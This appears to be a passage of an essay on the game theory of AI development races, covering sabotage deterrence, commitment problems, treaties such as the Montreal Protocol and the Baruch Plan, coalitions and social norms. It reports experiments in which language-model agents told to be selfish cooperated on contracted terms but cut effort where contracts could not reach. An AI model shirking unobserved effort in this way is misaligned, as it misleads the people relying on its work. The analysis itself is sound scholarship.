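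In one numerical example, the bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Higher stakes can help the bargain hold. If the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in this example, the laggard will accept a bargain at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to offer one.

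The bargain can also hold when monitoring is poor. Even if the laggard can do research in secret, the research may not be worth the expense and the risk of an accident when the breakthrough is far away. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. But a leader that has a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the deal then collapses.

This bargain restrains only the laggard. The leader continues to the breakthrough, just as the five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons under the NPT, which calls for them to disarm eventually but sets no date. Two rivals could make the same bargain only if one were willing to lose. It would reduce the number of racers, and perhaps the pressure to cut corners, but it would not make the leader's project safe. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban may be better for humanity if the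 technology is dangerous enough.

### Threatening a rival's project

States can also try to make racing futile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which a state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If successful sabotage leaves its victim with a payoff of 0 in the basic prisoner's dilemma, racing alone has a lower expected payoff than joint restraint when sabotage succeeds more than 40 percent of the time.

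The main objection is that rivals may not be able to tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that governments can watch chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to respond.

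A state could lose the race by missing a rival's breakthrough, or start a war by acting on a false alarm. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to hold back if its rivals may attack anyway. In the same example, if sabotage stops 60 percent of lone racers, racing alone is worth 2. Holding back is worth more only if the rival mistakenly disables a restrained state's projects less than a third of the time.

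According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also expresses doubt that sabotage could reliably stop a project, and says the lines that states must not cross are unclear. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond that no superpower would do nothing while a rival built an insurmountable lead. They argue that the impulse to sabotage will exist with or without a doctrine, and that the task is to make it stable. That is a good reason for rivals to agree in advance on what counts as a threat, but they would still need verification, without which the scheme is dangerous.

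### The treaty that protected the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest evidence that a well-designed agreement can change what is in a country's interest. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, were destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. A country that gave them up alone bore the whole cost but got only a small share of the benefit.

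The protocol would not bind anyone until countries accounting for at least two thirds of 1986 world consumption had joined. There were few large producers to persuade. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* counts 46 early members, including all the major producing countries. Manufacturers in those countries could also switch to substitutes and stay in business. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and members agreed in 2016 to phase those down too (Braun 2023, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*).

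The treaty banned members from trading CFCs, or products that used them, with non-members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market left to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, which gave the remaining countries more reason to join. The ban also discouraged manufacturers from moving production to non-member countries.

The treaty gave poorer countries extra time and money. By 2012, its fund had supported more than 6,000 projects worth over $2.5 billion, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Success in the making* (2012). Every country had joined the treaty by 2009.

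Members have eliminated more than 99 percent of the controlled chemicals, according to UN weather agency figures in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). Levels of ozone-destroying substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since around 2000, SciTechDaily's *This Year’s Antarctic Ozone Hole Was Shockingly Small* (2025) reports. The ozone hole still varies with the weather. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles, but a NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

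A race for a decisive lead has some of the same advantages. It usually has few competitors, and in AI they depend on chips from a specific supply chain. Carlsmith considers this dependence a source of leverage. A coalition could refuse to sell those chips to outsiders, much as the Montreal members refused to trade CFCs with non-members.

Refrigerator makers could give up CFCs and go on selling refrigerators, but a state that gives up a decisive lead in a technology race has nothing comparable to switch to. A fund that covers the cost of new equipment is also much cheaper than one that compensates a great power for giving up its chance of dominance.

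A race also leaves less time to catch a cheat. Some producers in China kept making CFC-11, a banned chemical, until atmospheric monitoring exposed them and emissions fell again. Their cheating may have delayed the recovery of the ozone layer by a few years. In a race, a few years of cheating could be enough to win, and a trade ban would do little to deter a state that expected to dominate its trading partners by the time the ban took effect.

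Having only two or three competitors does not make up for all this. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves a version of Olson's claim that only small groups can fully cooperate without an outside enforcer, but finds that how small the group must be depends on the problem. Even three countries can be too many, although 200 are few enough for some problems.

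## The case that bargaining between rivals breaks down

Racing is dangerous and expensive, so rivals who expect to race should be able to find a deal that both prefer. Each could take roughly what it expects to get from the race, and they could split what they save by not racing. This idea in economics goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain freely and easily will make such deals. Anyone who expects bargaining to fail has to explain what prevents a deal.

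Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, raised the same question about war. A government may have good reasons to think a war worth fighting, but that doesn't explain why the two sides didn't agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon finds two convincing explanations that don't assume irrationality. One side may later have reason to break the deal, or the sides may hide what they know about their own strength and determination. Other theorists add that some parties will stay out of an agreement, and that it may be impossible to write down the terms it needs.

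### Promises that stop paying

In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), a character called the Foole asks why anybody should keep a covenant when they would gain more by breaking it. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party performs later, so the other has to trust it in the meantime. The Foole sees why it made sense to promise, but once the other side has done its part, he already has what he wanted from the promise. A laboratory whose rival has already stopped work is in the same position, since with the basic payoffs it gets 3 if it stops too and 5 if it carries on.

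Hobbes answers that people survive by joining others for protection, and that a known promise-breaker can join only if the others make a mistake, which nobody should stake their life on. This is a good argument against cheating people who can expel the cheat afterwards, but a weaker one if the cheat ends up stronger than all of them. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. A gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate, so their truce isn't safe even if they would otherwise be neighbors for life.

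Fearon doubts that states are often in exactly this position, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. A technology that gave its first owner a decisive lead would put states closer to it. Hobbes thought covenants needed a sovereign to enforce them, and rival states don't have one.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to answer the Foole without relying on a sovereign. He compares straightforward maximizers, who do whatever benefits them most at each moment, with constrained maximizers, who keep fair bargains but only with people who seem likely to keep them too. If everyone could tell which kind of person they were dealing with, constrained maximizers would get 3 from dealing with each other, while straightforward maximizers would find nobody to exploit and would get 1. People would therefore do better by being the kind who keep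 their promises.

Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier assumes only that they can guess better than chance. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and half are straightforward maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other with probability *p*, a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one with probability *q*, and everyone gets 1 without cooperation. A constrained maximizer then averages 1 + *p* − *q*/2, while a straightforward one averages 1 + 2*q*. Keeping promises is the better strategy if *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, *p* must be more than 6.5 times *q*.

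Rival governments and companies will often fail this test. They try hard to hide their plans, and a leader who is sincere today can't show what a successor will do. Critics also object that it may be rational to adopt a disposition but not to act on it. Once others have trusted a constrained maximizer, it would still gain more by cheating them. Gauthier replies that if it was rational to adopt the disposition, it is rational to act on it, which is what the Foole denies.

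The same difficulty explains why rivals can't settle a race by drawing lots for a prize that only one of them can have. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that an indivisible prize doesn't rule out a deal. If two equal rivals each have half a chance of winning a dangerous race, they could toss a coin and let the winner develop the technology alone and carefully. Each would keep the same chance of the prize without the added danger of racing. But the loser of the toss would have a strong incentive to start racing again.

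### Power that is about to shift

A rival that accepts a deal today may reject it after growing stronger. Suppose two rivals are bargaining over a prize, such as control of a market, that is worth 1 in every period. One is about to make a breakthrough that will raise its chance of winning a conflict from 50 to 90 percent. The winner would take the whole prize from then on, and the conflict would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stream of prizes has a present value of 10.

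A conflict today gives each side an average of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a period, worth 4 in all. If they shared the prize equally forever, each would get 5. But after the breakthrough, the rising side could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a period by fighting, worth 8 in all, so it would accept no less than 8. That would leave its rival at most 2. Even if the declining side received all of today's prize as compensation, waiting would give it only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, compared with 4 from a conflict today. It does better by acting now, through an attack, sabotage or a crash program of its own.

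Powell gives the general condition. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream, *M* what the declining side can secure by acting now, *M*′ what the rising side will be able to secure in the next period, and *δ* the discount factor. Bargaining must fail if

*M* > 1 + *δ*(*B* − *M*′).

Bargaining breaks down only if the shift in power is both large and fast. In the example, a deal is possible if the rising side's chance of winning goes no higher than about 77 percent, or if it climbs to 90 percent in equal steps over three periods. In the second case, the declining side could have the whole prize for those three periods. Together with what it keeps afterwards, that would be worth about 4.2.

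Bargaining breaks down here even though neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. The rising side would willingly promise to be generous later, but as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know the promise would be worthless once the rising side was dominant. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept, and need not fear an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not credibly promise that it wouldn't.

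Bargaining can also break down when one side fears that a concession will help its rival demand more. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Their refusal led to a war that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid. A laboratory asked to open its computers to a rival's inspectors has a similar worry.

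*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) applies the argument to politics within a country. People in power can't make binding promises, because no outside body could enforce them, so they may choose policies that leave society as a whole worse off. A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports this, finding that outcomes were better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when committing required a transfer of power.

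The rising side can sometimes save the deal by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too. Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader keeps passing older discoveries to the laggard, works the same way. Another remedy is to slow the shift in power. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities for this reason in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, though that paper is about conflict between people and AI systems. A cap is also an agreement, so it helps only if the parties keep it.

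There is also a deeper objection, which is that a country must decide to pursue a breakthrough, and it has no reason to begin if its rival would notice and attack first. Emery and colleagues report that the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro built a model on this idea and, unlike Fearon, found that war is possible only when the arming state can hide its progress. Better verification would therefore help with shifting power as well as with ordinary cheating.

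### Secrets worth keeping

Suppose two equally strong rivals are bargaining over a prize worth 1. A conflict would cost the first rival 0.1. It would cost the second either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only the second knows which. If the first demands 0.6 of the prize, the second will accept either way, since it can't expect more than 0.4 from a conflict. If the first demands 0.9, the second will accept only if its costs are high. Demanding 0.9 therefore gives the first rival 0.9 half the time and a conflict worth 0.4 the other half, for an average of 0.65. Since this is more than 0.6, the first rival demands 0.9, and half the time this leads to a conflict that the lower demand would have avoided.

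The second rival can't prevent this by announcing that it is ready to fight, because it would announce the same thing if it weren't. Fearon proves that in this kind of game, statements that carry no penalty generally leave both the demand and the risk of war unchanged. On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

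A signal is believable only if a bluffer would be afraid to send it. Such signals, like mobilizing an army, can start the war they are meant to prevent. In a technology race, a government that wants to show it will race unless it gets good terms can do so most convincingly by racing.

Governments also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had far better intelligence about the forces on both sides. But the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Emery and colleagues cite similar findings about arms races. In one model, states that look weak tend to arm in secret so they can bargain for better terms. In another, states prefer to conceal what they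 have even when this makes war more likely. Honesty wouldn't always make a race safer, since rivals who learn they are nearly level may compete harder.

Rivals who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what is fair. Two governments might both want equal restraint, but one takes this to mean a freeze at present levels and the other wants to catch up first. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that even superintelligent bargainers could fail this way, because each may have committed to refusing offers it considers unfair so that others won't exploit it. Ideas of fairness vary among people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers by Western students are usually between 42 and 48 percent, but in fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25 to 57 percent.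 Torges thinks AI developers have a better chance of agreeing early, while they can't yet tell whom the terms will favor.

Secrets explain why a conflict starts better than why it persists. Powell observes that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength and determination well, yet many such wars continue. Britain went to war in 1939 after it became more certain about Hitler's aims, because it had concluded that it couldn't live with them. A technology race may be different, since each discovery creates a new secret.

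Rivals nearly always have secrets, and states never have a common government above them, but most disputes between states don't end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance decides individual cases. Fearon accepts that constant conditions can't explain why one negotiation fails and another succeeds. His theory is good evidence that sensible rivals can fail to reach a deal, but it doesn't establish that they usually will.

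### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to stop a nuclear arms race ran into broken promises, shifting power and secrecy. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from the uranium mines onward, and inspect every country. No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender from punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working.

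Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. At the end of the year the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan never took effect.

Each proposal required the other side to act first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own project while the Americans still had their bombs, trusting them to disarm later. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs and trusted the Soviets to let inspectors in. The ban on vetoes was meant to create a sovereign that could enforce the agreement, but no authority could have punished either country without a major war.

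The order mattered so much because each step would have shifted power. Even after the United States gave up its last bomb, its scientists would still have known how to build one, while Soviet scientists who stopped work in 1946 would not have learned. But if the Soviets had carried on in secret, the United States would have given up its bombs and lost its advantage for nothing.

Both governments also had much to hide. The United States kept secret how few bombs it had, probably fewer than a dozen. The Soviet Union kept its project secret and tested a bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials expected. Inspectors there would also have seen how badly the war had weakened the country and where its most valuable targets were.

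The Baruch Plan's failure fits the theory well, but it may also fit a simpler explanation. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have given up the bomb on any terms, and some doubt that Baruch meant his terms to be acceptable. If they are right, the two governments were closer to deadlock than to a bargain that both wanted but couldn't secure.

### The advantage of staying out

Agreements among many parties face a further problem even if everyone who signs keeps every promise. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000), Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson point out that when agreements are voluntary, each party must first decide whether to join the negotiations, and only those who join can bargain. Someone who expects the others to reach a deal may prefer to stay out and still benefit from it.

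Suppose there are ten actors, and each one that holds back loses 3.5 units of benefit but gives 1 unit to every actor, including itself. Nobody will hold back alone, since that would mean a net loss of 2.5. If *n* actors form a coalition and all hold back, each member gets *n* − 3.5, so the smallest coalition that benefits its members has four.

Scott Barrett studied how large such coalitions can become in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the example, that is true only of a coalition of four:

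| Members who hold back | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | What a member gets by leaving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 | 65 |

If one of the four members leaves, the other three have no reason to continue, and the one that left gets nothing. A fifth actor would get 1.5 by joining but already gets 4 by staying out. In a coalition of five or more, any member can leave and rely on the rest to carry on. The ten actors therefore gain 26 in total, when they could have had 65, and 24 of that 26 goes to the six outsiders.

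Making restraint more valuable doesn't necessarily bring more members into a coalition. If each act gave everyone 2 instead of 1, a coalition of two would be worthwhile, and a third actor would prefer to stay out. The two would realize only a fifth of the possible gains, compared with two fifths before. Barrett's article is known for this result, that agreements tend to achieve least when the potential gains are largest.

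Even the coalition of four may never form, since every actor would rather be one of the six outside it. Dixit and Olson examine what happens when people decide separately whether to take part, each with the same probability of joining. With the numbers above, each actor has about an 11 percent chance of joining, and four or more join less than 2 percent of the time. They would do much better if they could agree in advance on which four should join, but actors can stay out of that negotiation too.

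The usual remedy is to penalize those who stay out of the agreement, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade ban. In this example, a penalty of more than 2.5 on each outsider would be enough to get all ten to join, provided the members had a reason to impose it.

Outsiders may also gain less from free-riding in a technology race than they do under a fishery or climate treaty. If a single reckless competitor can cause the disaster, restraint by the others does little good until everyone has joined. Each of the ten would then get 6.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, because there would be no deal without it. This removes the incentive to free-ride, but it gives every party a veto and a reason to demand large concessions for not using it. One government in deadlock, which prefers the race, can also ruin the agreement for the other nine.

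### Terms that nobody can write

An agreement may also fail because it can't cover everything that matters. Suppose a treaty limits the computing power that a country may use to train an AI system. Systems trained below the limit are harmless today, but someone may later find a better algorithm that makes them dangerous. If inspectors can measure computing power but can't detect the algorithm, the same limit has to apply before and after the discovery. A limit low enough to prevent dangerous work after the discovery would also block harmless work before it.

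Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) present a theorem about this problem in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They divide all possible states of the world into cells. A contract can respond to which cell the world is in, but not to differences between states within a cell. They call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains. The cooperation gap is the average difference, across states, between the highest possible total payoff and the highest that self-interested parties can reach in equilibrium under the contract. According to the theorem, this gap is greater than zero for every contract the parties could write.

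The theorem depends on the strong assumption that, whatever contract the parties choose, there is a positive probability of a state in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. Self-interested parties must fall short of the best outcome in such states and can at most equal it in all others, so on average they fall short. The assumption already contains almost the whole conclusion. Incontractible cells alone don't guarantee that the assumption holds, because parties may sometimes choose the best action without a rule that requires it.

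The argument assumes that defection is always the better choice, and Huang and colleagues give two conditions under which this holds. One is that some party can defect without leaving any evidence. The contract's fine or reward must then be the same for hidden betrayal as for restraint, so in the basic prisoner's dilemma the payoff from betrayal is still 2 higher. The other is that the temptation to defect is larger than any penalty the contract can impose. Both conditions are plausible in a race for a decisive lead, but each has to be established case by case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't apply where contracts can cover everything or penalties have no limit.

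The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a more general objection to theories of this kind in 1999. People who can't describe a future event may still foresee how much they could gain or lose from it, and they can write a contract about those payoffs instead. This requires them to commit not to renegotiate later, and critics doubt that they could. Rival states would find it even harder, because they can commit to so little else.

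Huang and colleagues also ran experiments with AI agents based on five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In one set, pairs of agents played prisoner's dilemmas in which they chose how much effort to make as well as whether to cooperate. A contract could refer to cooperation but not to effort. The researchers told some agents to maximize their own payoff and others to maximize the group's, and gave a third set neither instruction. Averaged over the five models, the agents reached the best joint outcome in these shares of games:

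| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximize the group's payoff | Nearly 100% | 100% | Nearly 100% |

Selfish agents under an enforced contract cooperated about 82 percent of the time, but they often put in less effort where the contract couldn't cover it. Removing the hidden choice of effort reduced the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts from 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. This supports the idea that much of the loss comes from terms that can't be written into a contract.

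The comparison with group-minded agents is less informative than the results for agents given no instruction to be selfish or group-minded, since the group-minded agents were told to pursue the result that the experiment measured. Most of the agents without either instruction kept an unenforced agreement, and they did about as well as under an enforced contract. Contracts fell far short mainly for agents told to be selfish.

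In a second set of experiments, groups of agents fished from a shared pond. An enforced contract did not increase the total catch, even when the fish grew back at a fixed, known rate and the agents could have written an ideal rule. The agents set limits that were much too strict and seldom revised them. This failure came from bad drafting, which a better negotiator could correct, and is unrelated to the theorem.

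Huang and colleagues warn that one selfish agent can ruin a group of generous ones. They suggest that AI agents might inspect each other's code before agreeing to work together. If that were possible, Gauthier's constrained maximizers could read intentions in a way that people can't.

Lawyers and diplomats have long dealt with surprises by naming someone to decide what to do when they arise. Carlsmith's proposal for a neutral body to certify AI projects works this way, so nobody has to describe every dangerous system in advance. Within a country, a regulator can act as the certifier. But rival states would have to trust the certifier with decisions that could make them lose the race, and either state could later refuse to obey.

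### Those without a seat at the table

Even a perfect bargain between the racers could leave everyone else in danger. Suppose two companies each stand to gain 1 from a technology if it works and to lose 9 if it causes a disaster. Both could accept a risk of up to 10 percent. If the disaster would also cost 98 other people 9 each, and those people gain nothing if the technology works, then the project is worth the risk for the whole group only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.2 percent. The two companies have no selfish reason to adopt that lower limit.

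In Coase's model, the other 98 would pay the companies to be more careful, but people in large groups rarely organize to do so, for the reasons Olson gave. Future people can't pay, vote, sue or threaten anyone, although an extinction or a ruined atmosphere would harm them more than it would harm the people who took the risk. A government can bargain for its living citizens, but it will protect later generations only as far as somebody alive today cares what happens to them.

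## The case that norms, loyalties and fears add what contracts lack

People sometimes refuse to do profitable things that would hurt strangers, even strangers who aren't born yet and can offer nothing in return. Those who expect bargaining to fail hope that such refusals can slow a technology race. A scientist may be ashamed to do what colleagues condemn, feel loyal to something wider than one laboratory, or find a weapon too horrible to work on. People don't have to be perfectly moral for this to work, as long as such feelings change enough decisions.

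### Rules that nobody bargained for

Two men can row a boat in time without promising each other anything. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume thought property began in much the same way. Each person left his neighbors' goods alone because he expected them to do the same, and the rule grew stronger as people saw the harm that came from breaking it. Hume argued that promises couldn't have come first, since promising is itself a convention.

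Hume only partly supports the case for norms, because his rowers cooperate out of self-interest. A rower who stops pulling gains nothing, whereas a competitor who races against a restrained rival may gain a great deal. Hume also thought that kindness to strangers was too weak to restrain greed, and that people had to restrain it out of self-interest. His conventions develop through repeated experience with breaches, which a race may not allow if a single breach can decide it.

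In 1893 the sociologist Émile Durkheim called self-interest "the least constant thing in the world," because it can make two people allies today and enemies tomorrow. He argued that every contract rests on rules the parties never negotiated. The law determines who can make a contract, what they can sell and what happens in cases they forgot to mention, and custom and professional duty supply much of the rest. Smith replies in *Social Laws, Part 10* that Herbert Spencer, the philosopher Durkheim was criticizing, never denied that the law must define a valid contract, so the disagreement is partly about words. Rival states have no common legislature to supply these rules, so a treaty between them depends even more on unwritten ones, such as the expectation that a new government will honor its predecessor's promises.

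Even businesses that can go to court may seldom do so. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly from companies with plants in Wisconsin. One packaging manufacturer had checked a sample of its orders from four years in the 1950s and found that, depending on the year, it had failed to agree on terms or make a binding contract in 60 to 75 percent of them. By law, a customer who canceled an order owed the seller its lost profit, but all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about this expected to be able to cancel and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel.

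Macaulay found that two norms served much of the purpose of contracts: firms should keep their commitments, and they should make a good product and stand behind it. People gossiped at trade meetings and country clubs about firms that broke these norms. But much of this good behavior came from wanting more orders. Firms were also more careful when the stakes were high. Some makers of special machines insisted on complete written agreements because so much of their capital was tied up in each machine. Car dealers sued manufacturers that had ended their franchises, since they had no relationship left to protect. A race for a decisive lead is more like these exceptions than a routine order for packaging.

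### What a norm does to the payoffs

The social theorist Jon Elster distinguishes rational action, which aims at a result, from following a norm, which people do whatever the result. They follow norms because of other people's disapproval and their own shame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains a more exact definition by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. People follow a social norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. (They may also expect punishment if they don't.) Without those beliefs, the same people may ignore the norm.

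Kreps, in *The Interaction Between Norms and Economic Incentives*, distinguishes people who keep a costly norm because others will treat them better from people who think it desirable in itself. The difference matters when nobody is watching. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, however, both motives have the same effect, which is to make racing more costly. Suppose racing costs the racer 3 in shame or exclusion. The result depends on whether the racer pays this cost in every case or only when the rival has held back:

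| What the two sides do | No norm | Racing always costs 3 | Racing costs 3 only if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for racing while the rival holds back | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff to each if both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Payoff to each if both race | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Payoff for holding back while the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the racer always bears the penalty, it works like a fine, and a penalty above 2 makes holding back the best choice. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each side wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. A norm this weak may leave one side far ahead. A strong norm that only one side feels may do the same, since that side gets 0 and its rival gets 5.

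Many people feel no shame about breaking a rule that everyone else is breaking. If racing costs *k* only when the rival has held back, and *k* is more than 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, and Bicchieri describes the effect of norms in general in the same way. With these payoffs, holding back is the better bet only if the chance that the rival will hold back is greater than

1/(*k* − 1).

If the norm's penalty for racing is 3, each side must be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same, and a penalty of 6 lowers that threshold to 20 percent. Any norm, however strong, stops working when distrust is high enough. Each side's trust in the other can therefore matter as much as how strongly it disapproves of racing.

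A change at one laboratory can destroy such a norm. Suppose ten laboratories hold back. The most committed would do so alone, the next would do so if at least one other did, the next if at least two others did, and so on up to the least committed, which holds back only if all nine others do. If a new owner takes over the most committed laboratory and starts racing, the least committed starts racing too, because only eight others are still holding back. The next least committed needs eight others to hold back and now has only seven, so it also races, and so on until all ten are racing. But if every laboratory were willing to hold back as long as at least seven others did, the other nine would still hold back after the new owner started racing.

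Someone also has to impose the social penalty. Shunning a firm may mean losing a useful partner, so each of the others would rather leave it to someone else. Private shame doesn't need anyone else to enforce it, but it restrains only the people who feel it.

### Cases that contracts do not reach

A treaty that limits computing power does not restrict a new algorithm that makes small systems dangerous. A norm against building what nobody can control would apply to the algorithm as soon as people understood what it could do. In Macaulay's study, the customs of each industry similarly filled gaps in written agreements. Some businessmen preferred vague terms because they could settle problems as they arose. They worried that a partner with a detailed contract would do only what it required.

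But vague norms leave room for self-serving interpretations. In a 2010 experiment by Erte Xiao and Bicchieri, an investor could send money to a second player, who could keep it or return some. Most second players returned something when both had started with the same amount, but most returned nothing when the investor had started with twice as much. Returning the favor in that case would have made the players less equal, so the second players could claim that keeping the money was fair. A laboratory that is behind could use the same reasoning to exempt itself from a norm of restraint until it catches up.

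Norms can also work where nobody could prove a breach in court, because colleagues can stop working with someone they strongly suspect. Seven of the people Macaulay interviewed said their firms regularly used a type of supply agreement that Wisconsin courts probably wouldn't enforce. None of the seven, including three company lawyers who knew the law, thought this mattered. Private shame doesn't depend on detection, so unlike a fine, it doesn't have to be increased to make up for breaches that enforcers miss.

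Still, many people behave worse when they can hide what they do. Bicchieri and Alex Chavez tested this in 2010 with a version of the ultimatum game. The first player could split $10 equally, keep $8, or toss a coin to decide between the two. Most participants thought others would consider both the equal split and the coin toss fair. Players chose the coin most often when their partners could see whether they had tossed it. When partners couldn't tell a lost toss from a deliberate choice, players most often chose to keep $8. Norms are therefore more promising against breaches that insiders can see but not prove than against breaches that nobody else can see.

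Norms can also help rivals settle on the same limit. Suppose each side would keep to a limit if the other did, but there are four equally plausible limits and the sides can't discuss which to choose. If they choose at random, they will match only a quarter of the time. That is too seldom to justify holding back in the stag hunt above, where each needs to be more than 50 percent sure of the other. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies in wartime could reach an unspoken understanding to use no poison gas much more easily than one to use only a certain amount, because "none" stands out in a way that no particular amount does.

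The most obvious line to draw isn't always a good one. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes resistance to research on geoengineering, which would cool the planet through methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also opposed the small experiments that could provide evidence. Two simple lines can also be worse than none. Elster describes one union that insists on equal pay for equal work and another that insists on equal pay for everyone. Each is sure its demand is just, so they may never agree.

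### Acts that are not for sale

Ordinary shame can lose its effect as the prize grows. If racing alone were worth 50 instead of 5, a shame penalty of 3 would make no difference, and restraint would require a penalty of more than 47. A taboo could survive a larger prize, because people who accept it don't weigh the advantages of the act at all. Some scholars think the use of nuclear weapons has become taboo in this sense.

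The best experimental evidence that people can reason this way comes from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All opposed the compromises in the deals. Some also held a sacred value, meaning they rejected any trade on the issue no matter how much it would benefit their people. 46 percent of the settlers felt this way about giving up land.

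Ginges and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of a deal. In one survey of settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank in return for a peace treaty with a Palestinian state. The second added American aid of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third had no aid, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

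Adding money to the deal reduced opposition among settlers without a sacred value, but made those with one angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The Palestinian surveys had similar results. Symbolic concessions from the other side had the opposite effect on people with sacred values, and roughly halved the odds that Palestinian students would express intense anger and disgust. Participants didn't think these concessions made a successful peace more likely, so better prospects for peace probably don't explain the change.

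The experiments measured what people said about imaginary offers, which may differ from what they would do about real ones. They are still good evidence that some commitments don't respond to material incentives in the usual way. Paying for restraint could therefore offend people who already consider the alternative unthinkable, and payments or fines can weaken a norm by making a breach look like something people can buy. But the people in the experiments already held these values, so the results are no evidence that a government can create a taboo when it needs one.

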